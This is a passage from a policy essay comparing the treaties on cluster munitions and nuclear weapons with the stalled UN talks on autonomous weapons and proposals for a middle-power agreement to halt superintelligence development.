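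Governments outside the treaty also transfer cluster munitions. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send almost 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions, held by Türkiye. Private companies from Türkiye, Bulgaria and the United States would carry out the transfer. Bulgaria belongs to the treaty, and it is hard to see how it could allow this without breaching the ban on transferring cluster munitions or helping others to do so.

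In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. The annual survey also found signs of new production in eight other countries, including Poland and Romania, both members of NATO and the European Union.

### Did the stigma reach outsiders?

For some years there was evidence that it did. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would not use cluster munitions with a failure rate above one per cent. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because political approval for exports was hard to get. The treaty probably contributed to these decisions, although Saudi Arabia's use of the weapon in Yemen had also embarrassed Washington.

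The Pentagon dropped its deadline in 2017, before it had taken effect. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 non-members, voted for the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty. Only Russia and the United States voted against it, the United States for the first time since the resolution was introduced in 2015. Voting for a resolution commits a government to very little, so the 25 non-member votes are weak evidence of restraint. The American vote is probably more informative because it was a change in position.

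The Cluster Munition Coalition (2025), the campaign behind the treaty, reports that Israel and Cambodia, neither of which has joined, protested when they believed an enemy had used cluster munitions against them. They evidently expected other governments to find the accusation damaging. But a country under attack has a strong motive to make such an accusation, and Israel's own use of cluster munitions in Lebanon gave the ban its momentum.

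The treaty has 112 members, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it. It had 110 members in 2022, so growth has nearly stopped. Nigeria, South Sudan and Vanuatu have joined since then, and Lithuania has become the first state to withdraw. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025.

Lithuania's government argued that Russia had used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine and would not hesitate to use them against NATO. It added that only two NATO countries bordering Russia, Lithuania and Norway, had joined the treaty. The second point is awkward to answer because it makes the treaty's failure to attract Lithuania's allies a reason to leave.

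Tamar Gabelnick, the coalition's director, said in 2025 that the decision had already affected the Mine Ban Treaty, and warned of a "wider domino effect". The timing fits her claim, since Lithuania and three other states recommended leaving the mine ban that same month. But the other four states that left the mine ban had never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and fear of Russia could explain all these decisions even if none influenced another. No other member had left the cluster munitions treaty by September 2026, when its parties held a review conference in Laos. A working paper for that conference from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) acknowledged "recent challenges to the norms", including the withdrawal and new transfers and use of cluster munitions.

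### From humanitarian conferences to a nuclear ban

Nuclear weapons were already covered by the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which almost every state had joined. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all members promised to pursue disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons thought the armed states were not keeping their promise to pursue disarmament, because they were modernising their arsenals and preferred a "step-by-step" approach with no end date. By 2010 some of the governments without nuclear weapons, encouraged by the new ban on cluster munitions, were arguing that any use of nuclear weapons would have catastrophic humanitarian consequences.

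In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on what nuclear weapons do to people and the environment. Survivors of nuclear explosions spoke alongside experts. The hosts deliberately gave very little time to deterrence, the theory that nuclear weapons keep the peace because nobody dares to attack a state that has them. Nuclear-armed states could dominate a discussion of strategy, but they had no special authority on how many burns patients a hospital can treat. After the last conference, in Vienna, 127 states supported a pledge to work towards prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons.

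After the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed to agree on a final document in 2015, supporters of a nuclear weapons ban took the matter to the UN General Assembly, a different step from those taken in 1996 and 2007. In the Assembly, 138 states voted to set up a working group, which recommended negotiating a ban. In October 2016 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a negotiating conference by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, and the full Assembly confirmed the decision in December.

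Negotiating through the United Nations changed the method. Any UN member could attend and vote without first endorsing a declaration in favour of a ban. The UN also had stricter rules for campaigners, and the conference excluded them and the ICRC from the closed meetings on the final text. The core group this time was Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, none of them in NATO.

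No state with nuclear weapons attended the negotiations, and the only NATO member there was the Netherlands, whose parliament had pressed its government to go. Delegates met for a week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July. They could work this fast because, as Human Rights Watch observes, those present mostly agreed on the treaty's purpose and its opponents had declined to come. On 7 July, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. It is the only one of the three treaties made this way that states adopted by a recorded vote.

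The opponents could not have defeated the treaty by attending the negotiations. If all 38 states that voted no in committee had gone to New York and voted no again, supporters would have needed 108 votes out of 161, and they had 122. By staying away, the opponents gave up the chance to shape the wording, which the United States had tried to do in 1997. They seem to have thought that any amendments they might win were not worth the authority their attendance would give the treaty.

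The treaty prohibits developing, testing, producing, stockpiling, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Members also may not let another state station nuclear weapons on their territory, or help or encourage anyone to do what the treaty forbids. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification.

### The first review conference

Members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then 75 states had ratified the treaty and another 26 had signed it. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, says 46 more states came as observers, so almost 150 governments took part in some form. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and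 North Korea. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) says NATO countries, South Korea, Japan and Australia, which all rely on American nuclear protection, are also outside the treaty.

The conference adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Consensus was easier to reach because no participant had nuclear weapons. The most practical decision set up a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with governments and organisations offering money or help. Members put off creating a trust fund, so the programme depends for now on voluntary contributions.

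*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". The declaration also warned that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems could increase the danger, and called on the nuclear-armed states, none of which attended, to keep their weapons under human control.

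### Stigma and arsenals

On the day states adopted the nuclear ban, the United States, Britain and France said it would not eliminate a single weapon, because it ignored the security concerns that made deterrence necessary. Their prediction has held so far, as no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty or reduced its arsenal because of it. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2017 by most outside estimates, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026. In its declaration, the review conference expressed alarm at new types of weapon and at states' growing reliance on deterrence.

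Other critics, mostly in NATO countries, add that public disapproval works unevenly. A campaign can pressure a government in London or Paris but is much less likely to succeed in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. If the treaty did have an effect, it might therefore weaken only the Western side.

Supporters reply that they never expected the armed states to disarm at once. They want to make the weapons illegitimate first, which is close to Bower's theory of how a treaty can influence states that reject it. They expect disarmament to follow slowly, and the treaty has been in force for less than six years. They can also point out that the consensus forums have done no better. Disputes blocked the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference again in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

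They have some evidence of a growing stigma, but it is weak. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the review conference had already influenced two nuclear-armed states. The week before the conference, Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and during the conference France extended its law on compensation for victims. The conference may have affected the timing. But France first passed a compensation law in 2010, seven years before the treaty, and British veterans had campaigned for decades. Both measures also concern past explosions, and a government can compensate test victims while still buying nuclear-armed submarines.

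Some investors have changed their policies too. ABP, the largest pension fund in the Netherlands, decided in 2018 to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. This is a better sign of stigma than a speech, because ABP is an institution in a NATO country whose government had voted against the treaty. The decision probably has a negligible effect on the weapons, because their makers sell to governments that will pay whatever the programme costs, so a higher cost of capital hardly matters to them. Textron was in a weaker position with its cluster munitions, since it depended on foreign orders that politicians could refuse to approve.

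### Peripheral and central weapons

The table compares the two treaties on points where the importance of the weapon might be expected to matter.

| | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for voting on the text | Endorse the Wellington Declaration | None, open to all UN members |
| Time to adoption | 15 months from the Oslo meeting | 7 months from the General Assembly's decision |
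| Countries with experience of making the weapon | 17 of 34 took part | None of the nine armed states took part |
| NATO members that signed | 18 of 26 when it opened | None |
| Weapons that members have destroyed under the treaty | 1.49 million | None |
| Members in late 2026 | 112 | 75 |

Human Rights Watch credits all three humanitarian treaties to four features: a common purpose, voting, clear deadlines and broad participation. These features seem to help governments finish a strong text quickly. But they cannot explain why 42 countries eliminated their stockpiles under the cluster munitions treaty and none did under the nuclear treaty, because both treaties had them. If anything, the nuclear talks went faster because fewer of the participants had anything to lose.

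The importance of the weapon explains the difference better. Douglas Roche, the Canadian campaigner, had predicted this difference in 1998 when he contrasted landmines with nuclear weapons. Britain could replace its cluster munitions with other artillery and bombs, with some loss of firepower, but it had no substitute for its nuclear weapons that its government thought would deter Russia. South Africa, which presided over the 2026 conference, once built nuclear weapons, but it dismantled them around 1990 for its own reasons, long before the ban existed.

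Allies were affected even more than the armed states. Most NATO countries have no nuclear weapons and could renounce owning them without giving anything up, as they had already done under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But they rely on an American promise to use such weapons on their behalf, and the ban on encouraging others makes that promise very hard to reconcile with membership. Article 21 had solved this problem for cluster munitions because an alliance can work well without them. A similar clause in the nuclear treaty would have allowed members to go on relying on the weapon they had just banned. Norway is the clearest example. It started the process on cluster munitions and hosted the first conference on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, but as a NATO member it has stayed out of the nuclear ban.

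Two treaties are a small sample, and the weapons differ in other ways. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, while dozens had made cluster munitions, so there were many more middle-sized producers to persuade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also recognises five states as nuclear-armed, which gives them a status to defend. But both differences stem largely from how much the weapon matters. Governments restricted the spread of nuclear weapons, and the states that had them kept them, because everyone thought they were decisive.

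A weapon's importance can also change with a country's circumstances. Finland stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty in 2008, when it was largely replacing its landmines with cluster munitions and so depended on them more. Lithuania considered cluster munitions dispensable when it ratified the ban in 2011. It left fourteen years later, though the treaty's text had not changed, because it no longer thought it could defend itself without the option of using them.

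## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons under the consensus rule

Autonomous weapons are the one AI technology for which campaigners and governments have openly considered repeating the Ottawa Process. The CCW's members took up the subject in 2013 and have yet to agree on any rules. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years. Most governments say they want a treaty, including several that led the processes on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, but none of them has moved the subject to another forum.

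The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A drone is autonomous in this sense if a soldier sends it to an area where its software searches for anything resembling a tank and attacks what it finds. The soldier knows roughly what the software is searching for, but not what the drone will hit or when. A drone that a soldier flies by remote control is not autonomous, because the soldier picks each target. An anti-personnel mine arguably fits the definition too, since nobody decides to attack the particular person who steps on it.

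### From a campaign to an expert group

A small network of academics, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), began warning about autonomous weapons in 2009. In October 2012 it joined Human Rights Watch, a founder of the landmine campaign, and five other organisations to set up a coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to the coalition's *Campaigner's Kit* (2019). The coalition's first aim was to get the subject onto the UN's agenda in Geneva, which it had done by 2014. The teaching text *autonomy in weapons systems* calls this extraordinarily swift.

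CCW members held three informal meetings, then began formal talks in 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts. Any member can attend, and the group works by consensus. In 2021 the Non-Aligned Movement, speaking for more than 100 states, called for a binding agreement. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one, so the review conference in December told the experts only to "consider proposals".

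According to Human Rights Watch, Russia refused to adopt the agenda in March 2022 because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly owing to sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine. The group lost two of its five days to the dispute and spent the other three in informal session. In July, Russia and India tried to stop a non-governmental organisation from commenting on the draft report, but many states, including the United States, defended its right to speak. Members also could not agree whether to meet for ten or twenty days the following year.

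The talks began to improve in 2023, when the CCW told the experts to formulate a "set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. The experts began work on a shared draft known as the rolling text. According to the *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), 42 states supported negotiating from that text in September 2025, and more than 70, over half of the CCW's members, did by March 2026.

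Supporters also went to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions can pass by vote without consensus. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a year later it adopted another by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee approved a further text by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against this text, as did Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

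These majorities are as large as the one for the 1996 landmine resolution, but they are little evidence of whether governments would support a move to another forum. The October text called on the CCW itself to "advance to negotiations", so a government could vote for it knowing that Russia could still block those negotiations in Geneva.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

Governments arrived at the November review conference with two main proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), summarising a report in The Guardian, says that 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, backed a call for such a negotiating mandate. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed a slower timetable, with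 15 days of talks a year in 2027 and 2028.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By midweek, 98 governments supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The table shows how the central phrase of the mandate changed during closed talks, as described in Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

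| When | What the draft told the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
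| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The wording matters because "negotiate" implies a treaty, while "elaborate" could apply to almost any document. The final text does not settle whether the instrument will be binding, and members could adopt it as a protocol only by consensus. Løvold's tone is scathing and he writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty, but the main facts match the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that people could see the glass as half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

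Russia and the United States both resisted binding rules, for somewhat different reasons. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2022 that Russia opposed any new rules. At the November conference, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions allowing him to accept "negotiations". The United States has mostly argued that each state should control its own weapons under the existing laws of war, and it prefers voluntary guidelines. According to Løvold, the objections on the last night came from Russia. The United States got much the same result without having to object, an effect of consensus that Ebo and Prizeman had warned about.

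### The case for leaving

Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that the CCW could not produce a treaty on autonomous weapons. It blamed the lack of a common purpose, the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines and attempts to exclude campaigners. It wanted any new process to correct all four problems, as it thought the processes behind the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons had done.

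The treaty it has in mind would prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control, and all those that target people. It would require human control over the rest. Many governments favour some version of this combination.

Human Rights Watch describes two routes to a treaty without choosing between them. A group of states could run an independent process, as Canada and Norway did, with its own conferences and a declaration that governments must endorse before they can vote. Or supporters could ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, as they did for the nuclear ban. An independent process would let its organisers give campaigners a large role and keep out states that wanted to weaken the text. But the organisers would have to find hosts and money, and some governments might consider the result less legitimate. A General Assembly process would start with the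 UN's authority, but opponents could attend and vote, and the conference might shut campaigners out of the final talks, as the nuclear ban conference did in 2017.

On legitimacy, Human Rights Watch points out that the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 members in 2022 and the CCW only 126. Some governments feared that leaving a forum where they had been demanding progress would look like bad faith. Human Rights Watch replies that the CCW's members agreed in 2019 that the convention was "an appropriate framework" for the subject, not that it was the only one.

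The paper's argument is weaker on the military powers. It says supporters should not be daunted if the states that develop and use autonomous weapons stay away, and notes that the absence of nuclear-armed states made it easier to write an ambitious nuclear ban. Their absence did make the text easier to write, but no nuclear-armed state has given up a weapon under that treaty, so the ban is a poor precedent for anyone who wants to change what armies do.

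### Why nobody has left

A lack of supporters does not explain why the talks have produced no treaty. The campaign counts 98 governments as supporters, almost exactly as many as the 97 that signed the Brussels Declaration in June 1997, three months before states adopted the mine ban. Those 97 had gone further by endorsing a comprehensive ban and a particular draft, whereas the 98 have said only that they want binding rules. Still, Canada and its partners began the Ottawa Process with about 50 governments.

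There are also experienced organisers. Of the seven states behind the October proposal, Austria, Ireland and Mexico belonged to the core groups for all three earlier treaties, and Belgium, New Zealand and Brazil belonged to one each. The seven look much like a core group, but they asked the CCW for a protocol.

Governments that wanted to leave the CCW talks had no obvious moment to do so between 2022 and November 2026. They had reasons to wait, because each mandate had an end date and support for binding rules grew at almost every meeting. A government that walked out in 2024 or 2025, while the rolling text was advancing, could have been blamed if the talks then failed. The 2023 mandate expired only this year.

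They have one now, and Løvold writes that states serious about the subject will have to pursue it elsewhere. In 2006 Norway announced its process on cluster munitions on the last day of a failed CCW conference, but reports of the last night in Geneva in 2026 mention no such offer from any government. One could still come, since Axworthy set his deadline five months after the CCW had disappointed supporters of a mine ban. The new mandate may also cause another delay, because it gives cautious governments a reason to wait until 2028.

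Canada has stayed neutral, though it might seem the natural leader. Its government made a ban on fully autonomous weapons a foreign policy priority, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy* (2020). The same organisation later complained that the government never carried this out. In March 2022, Canada joined Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in proposing what appeared to be voluntary principles, according to Project Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons*. It did not join the 23 countries calling for limits on certain types of weapon.

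Canada has said it supports a ban and has contributed papers on how the laws of war apply, but it has avoided supporting negotiations on binding rules. The policy brief on Canada calls this posture "studied ambiguity". It urges Canada to take a stand by backing the rolling text inside the CCW, not by starting another Ottawa Process.

Canada's ties to the United States are probably part of the explanation. Project Ploughshares' *Canada in the Crosswinds* (2026) reports that a Canadian state corporation arranged C$2.07 billion of defence contracts with the Pentagon in the year to March 2025, a record and 91 per cent more than the year before. Canada was also an American ally in 1997, when it defied Washington over mines. But its forces had little use for mines, whereas its main ally is now spending heavily on autonomous systems. Branka Marijan, one of the journal's contributors, thought after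 government consultations in January 2026 that Canada would also need more diplomats and specialists to have much influence.

### What is different about the weapon

Rosert and Sauer's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020) is the closest comparison of the campaigns on autonomous weapons, landmines and blinding lasers. It examines how each campaign described the problem, whom it mobilised and which forum it chose. Rosert and Sauer conclude that the autonomous weapons campaign copied its predecessors too closely. The campaign argued that the weapons could not tell civilians from soldiers, asked for a prohibition, and started in the CCW with the option of leaving later. They think autonomous weapons differ too much from mines for this approach to work well.

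#### Harm that is hard to document

Landmine campaigners could show journalists a ward full of amputees, but for most of the past thirteen years, campaigners against autonomous weapons have had to describe future victims.

This is a handicap, but the ban on blinding lasers shows that campaigners can overcome it. In 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus, with all the major military powers involved, to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before armies had brought them into general use. People could easily imagine blindness, and the ICRC could describe the injury in detail and explain why surgeons could not repair it. The United States and the Soviet Union had also agreed in 1989 not to use such lasers against each other.

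Some of the harm from autonomous weapons is already happening. The policy brief on Canada says that armies have arguably already used AI targeting and weapons with very little human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran. Activists quoted by ABC News are more cautious, saying that drones that can strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widely used.

Recent use of autonomous weapons has helped the campaign less than one might expect, because the evidence is hard to collect. A surgeon can usually tell that a mine caused a blast injury to the foot, but a wound from an autonomous drone looks the same as one from a piloted drone, and often only the army that launched the drone knows which it was. Much of the reporting from Gaza also concerns software that recommends targets to officers. Those systems may kill many civilians, but they fall outside the ICRC's definition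 because an officer still makes the final decision.

#### A category that is hard to define

Negotiators in 1997 argued for weeks about what counted as an anti-personnel mine, but they all knew what a mine looked like. Autonomy, by contrast, is a capability that many kinds of weapon have to different degrees. For decades, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because no sailor could react in time, and hardly anyone wants to ban these guns.

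The cluster munitions treaty dealt with a similar difficulty by listing features that an outsider could check. That would be much harder for autonomous weapons, because two drones that look identical may differ only in their software, and an update could turn one into the other. Combat in Ukraine has made the distinction even harder to draw, since a pilot may choose a target and let the drone steer itself for the last few hundred metres when jamming cuts the radio link. People would disagree about whether that drone is autonomous.

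For this reason, Rosert and Sauer recommend replacing the demand for a ban with a positive duty to keep human control over the use of force. Governments would then make a commitment about how they fight, whatever equipment they have. Negotiators would not have to list forbidden objects, but they would still have to say how much control is enough. Such a duty is also harder to explain to the public than "ban landmines".

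#### A weapon that armies want

The governments buying autonomous weapons expect a great deal from them, though no one could yet write a study of these weapons like Blagden's on mines. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes Ukraine as a laboratory for robot combat. The 2025 US national security strategy promises dominance in autonomous weapons. Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes meant to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

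Hiebert also recounts a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance, or in fully autonomous lethal weapons until it could be sure that they would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the same day it reached an agreement with OpenAI, a competitor. OpenAI said its contract kept its models out of weapons by limiting them to remote servers. The episode shows how strongly the Pentagon objects to a supplier's limits, though the dispute was not only about weapons.

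This difference between mines and autonomous weapons has grown more than any other since the campaign began. It also explains the ban on blinding lasers better than how vividly people can imagine blindness does. Armies gave up blinding lasers easily because they saw little need for them, and they kept lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs.

#### Experts and campaigners

The campaign against autonomous weapons had experts from the start because ICRAC's academics helped found it, whereas the landmine campaign gained the support of retired generals only later. Within a few years, these academics went from obscurity to the centre of a worldwide coalition, and ICRAC became more like an ordinary advocacy group. This gave its members access to diplomats but could make them look less like independent scientists.

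The disagreement is mainly about which argument to use. Campaigners have argued that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate, a claim borrowed from the landmine case. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn that this implies the weapons become acceptable once they can distinguish soldiers from civilians. Sauer belongs to ICRAC and is sympathetic to the campaign. He and Rosert would rather argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

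Governments that want autonomous weapons already argue that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties, as Russia, India and the United States did at the talks in July 2022. Russia added that machines do not panic, and Cuba replied that panic may be a good thing in someone about to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross and a growing number of lawyers still doubt that a machine can follow the laws of war in every circumstance, because it must judge, for instance, whether the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. But image recognition has improved greatly since 2012, and each improvement weakens this argument. Better technology does not weaken the argument that being killed by a machine violates human dignity, although that argument may persuade defence ministries less.

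### The case for staying

Defenders of the CCW say that rules on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the states that build most of these weapons. Russia, China, the United States, India and Israel all take part in CCW meetings, partly because of the consensus rule. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Hiebert, worries that negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities" as armies adopt AI faster than diplomats can discuss it. A treaty written by countries without such weapons would widen that gap. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer considers regulation within the CCW difficult but feasible.

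This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for mines. The mine ban achieved a lot without the great powers because dozens of countries had mines to destroy. Far fewer have advanced autonomous weapons, but the number is growing, and a treaty might influence future buyers even if it did not affect today's leading producers. France and Germany support negotiations and have large arms industries, so an independent process would include some states with something to give up. The United Kingdom, whose change of position helped greatly on cluster munitions, did not back the call by the 50 states.

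But attending meetings does not restrain a state, and Russia could let a protocol pass and never join it. The military powers might accept a text they helped to write in the CCW, but thirteen years of talks have produced only a promise to elaborate something by 2028.

Voluntary agreements have not kept the military powers engaged either. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a non-binding plan on military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that refused. Hiebert advises middle powers to keep writing a code of conduct anyway, so that it is ready when the military powers want one.

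Rosert and Sauer suggest that supporters compromise by staying in the CCW but challenging its consensus rule and pressing for a majority vote. Supporters might have enough votes. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they are 77 per cent of its 128 members, well over two-thirds. But opponents could object to changing the rule, and if they lost, they would have little reason to keep coming. Supporters would then have roughly the treaty they could have made outside the CCW, with the same states missing, although it would carry the CCW's name and they could not be accused of walking out.

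## Proposals for a frontier AI agreement led by middle powers

No standing body is negotiating binding limits on frontier AI, so, unlike governments that want rules on autonomous weapons and can stay in the CCW or leave it, those that want such limits would have to start new negotiations. Several campaigners and researchers think middle powers should do this, and one group has published a fairly complete treaty design. Governments have so far issued joint appeals and spent money on their own AI.

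### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The design comes from *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a late 2025 paper by Gabriel Alfour and colleagues. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht, one of its critics, attributes it to two AI safety organisations, ControlAI and Conjecture.

Alfour and colleagues think that a country that fully automated AI research would keep pulling ahead until no other country could resist it. Middle powers can't win that race, and they can't order the superpowers to stop. They may end up allying with one superpower and hoping that it respects their independence after it wins. Alfour and colleagues call this the "Vassal's Wager". The wager also depends on the winner keeping control of its AI.

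Amadori, who works at ControlAI and wrote on the geopolitical model behind the proposal, gives a longer version of the argument in *The Three Filters*. Amadori argues that each developer gains by being slightly less careful than its rivals. A government that understood the stakes would seize the leading project or try to steal it, and a superpower that was about to lose would go to war. Only shared knowledge that nobody is building superintelligence would remove these pressures.

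These proposals rest on a forecast that the first superintelligence would give whoever controlled it permanent power over everyone else. If the lead were large but temporary, like the American lead in nuclear weapons after 1945, there would still be a case for a treaty, but a much weaker case for extreme measures.

The paper largely leaves it to other proposals to set limits on AI development and decide how to check compliance. It refers to the draft by Scher and colleagues, who expect the United States and China to lead. Alfour and colleagues ask how other countries could push those two into such an agreement if neither wanted it.

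Under this proposal, members would impose export controls on AI-related hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on a penalty for crossing each one, so that potential targets would know the consequences of each step. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that any retaliation would fall on the whole group.

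In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves against it. Legally, this is the weakest part of the design. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Article 103 says that duties under the Charter override those in any other treaty. An agreement among members that training an AI system counts as an attack would not remove the Charter's protection from a country that disagreed.

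The clause is also dangerous on the proposal's own assumptions. If a superpower losing the race would go to war, one that is winning might well go to war after a strike on its data centres, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

Alfour and colleagues hope it would not come to that. As the group grew, staying out would become more harmful, and each superpower could badly damage its rival's position by joining first. They concede that this works only if it happens early, because a government that thinks it is close to total victory might accept even complete economic isolation for a few years. One of them has since said it would be surprising if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use any of its penalties.

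### Penalties in place of stigma

The Mine Ban Treaty had nothing like this. Its ban on transfers was a kind of export control, but it covered only mines, and members took no measures against governments that stayed out. They kept trading with the United States, and many remained its military allies. They relied on stigma to influence outsiders, but it had a weak and uneven effect on the major military powers.

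Superintelligence gives governments a reason to want something faster. Each government that joined the mine ban destroyed its own mines, which did some good whatever the United States or Russia decided. A middle power that renounces superintelligence has none to destroy and probably could not build it anyway. Almost all the benefit would therefore have to come from changing what outsiders do, and if the forecast is right, an outsider needs to build superintelligence only once.

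As precedents for the trade restrictions, Alfour and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows members to export nuclear material only under safeguards. But Washington and Moscow helped to write both treaties and joined them, so the strongest states were among those restricting everyone else. It is hard to find a case in which middle powers successfully imposed such restrictions on the two strongest states in the world.

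Advocates of a frontier AI treaty rarely cite landmines. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) draws on nuclear weapons instead, and Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* compares frontier AI with dangerous pathogens, which scientists are supposed to handle only in secure laboratories. The writers who do mention landmines are mostly discussing other subjects, such as autonomous weapons in the case of Kamnerdrat and Human Rights Watch. Zaghloul used Finland's exit from the mine ban as a warning about its appeal on frontier AI.

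### What 20 per cent would take

The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Alfour and colleagues wanted a threshold high enough to put pressure on a superpower but still reachable without one signing. Governments could sign early to show one another that they were willing, without taking on heavy burdens while the group was still too small to matter.

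The European Union and five other rich democracies are the obvious candidates. The table uses rounded World Bank figures for 2024.

| | GDP (trillion US dollars) | Population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 19.4 | 450 |
| Japan | 4.0 | 124 |
| United Kingdom | 3.6 | 69 |
| Canada | 2.2 | 41 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 27 |
| South Korea | 1.7 | 52 |
| Total | About 33 | 763 |
| Share of the world | 29 per cent | 9 per cent |
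| Needed for 20 per cent | About 22 | About 1,630 |

These countries pass the GDP test easily. Adjusting for price differences lowers their share to a little under a quarter of world GDP, which is still enough. The EU alone has about 17 per cent, so it would need only Japan or the United Kingdom to reach 20. The other five together have about 12 per cent, so they would not pass without the EU.

They fall about 865 million people short of the population requirement. India, with 1.45 billion, could close the gap alone. Without India, China or the United States, at least four more countries would have to join. Indonesia (283 million), Nigeria (233 million), Brazil (212 million) and Bangladesh (174 million) would together be just enough, and Pakistan could replace any one that refused. The first four belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, but joining it did not oblige them to sanction anyone.

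The Mine Ban Treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, from countries of any population, so India's absence did not delay it. Under the 20 per cent rule, a handful of populous countries would decide whether the AI agreement took effect. Most of them have little frontier AI and many problems that are more urgent, and they could reasonably ask for money or access to technology in return for ratifying.

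A weighted threshold still makes sense. In 1997 some governments wanted more than 40 ratifications because they did not want to give up a weapon when few others had done so. The same worry is much stronger when members have to cut off trade with the world's two largest economies. Five small countries that did this alone would only hurt themselves.

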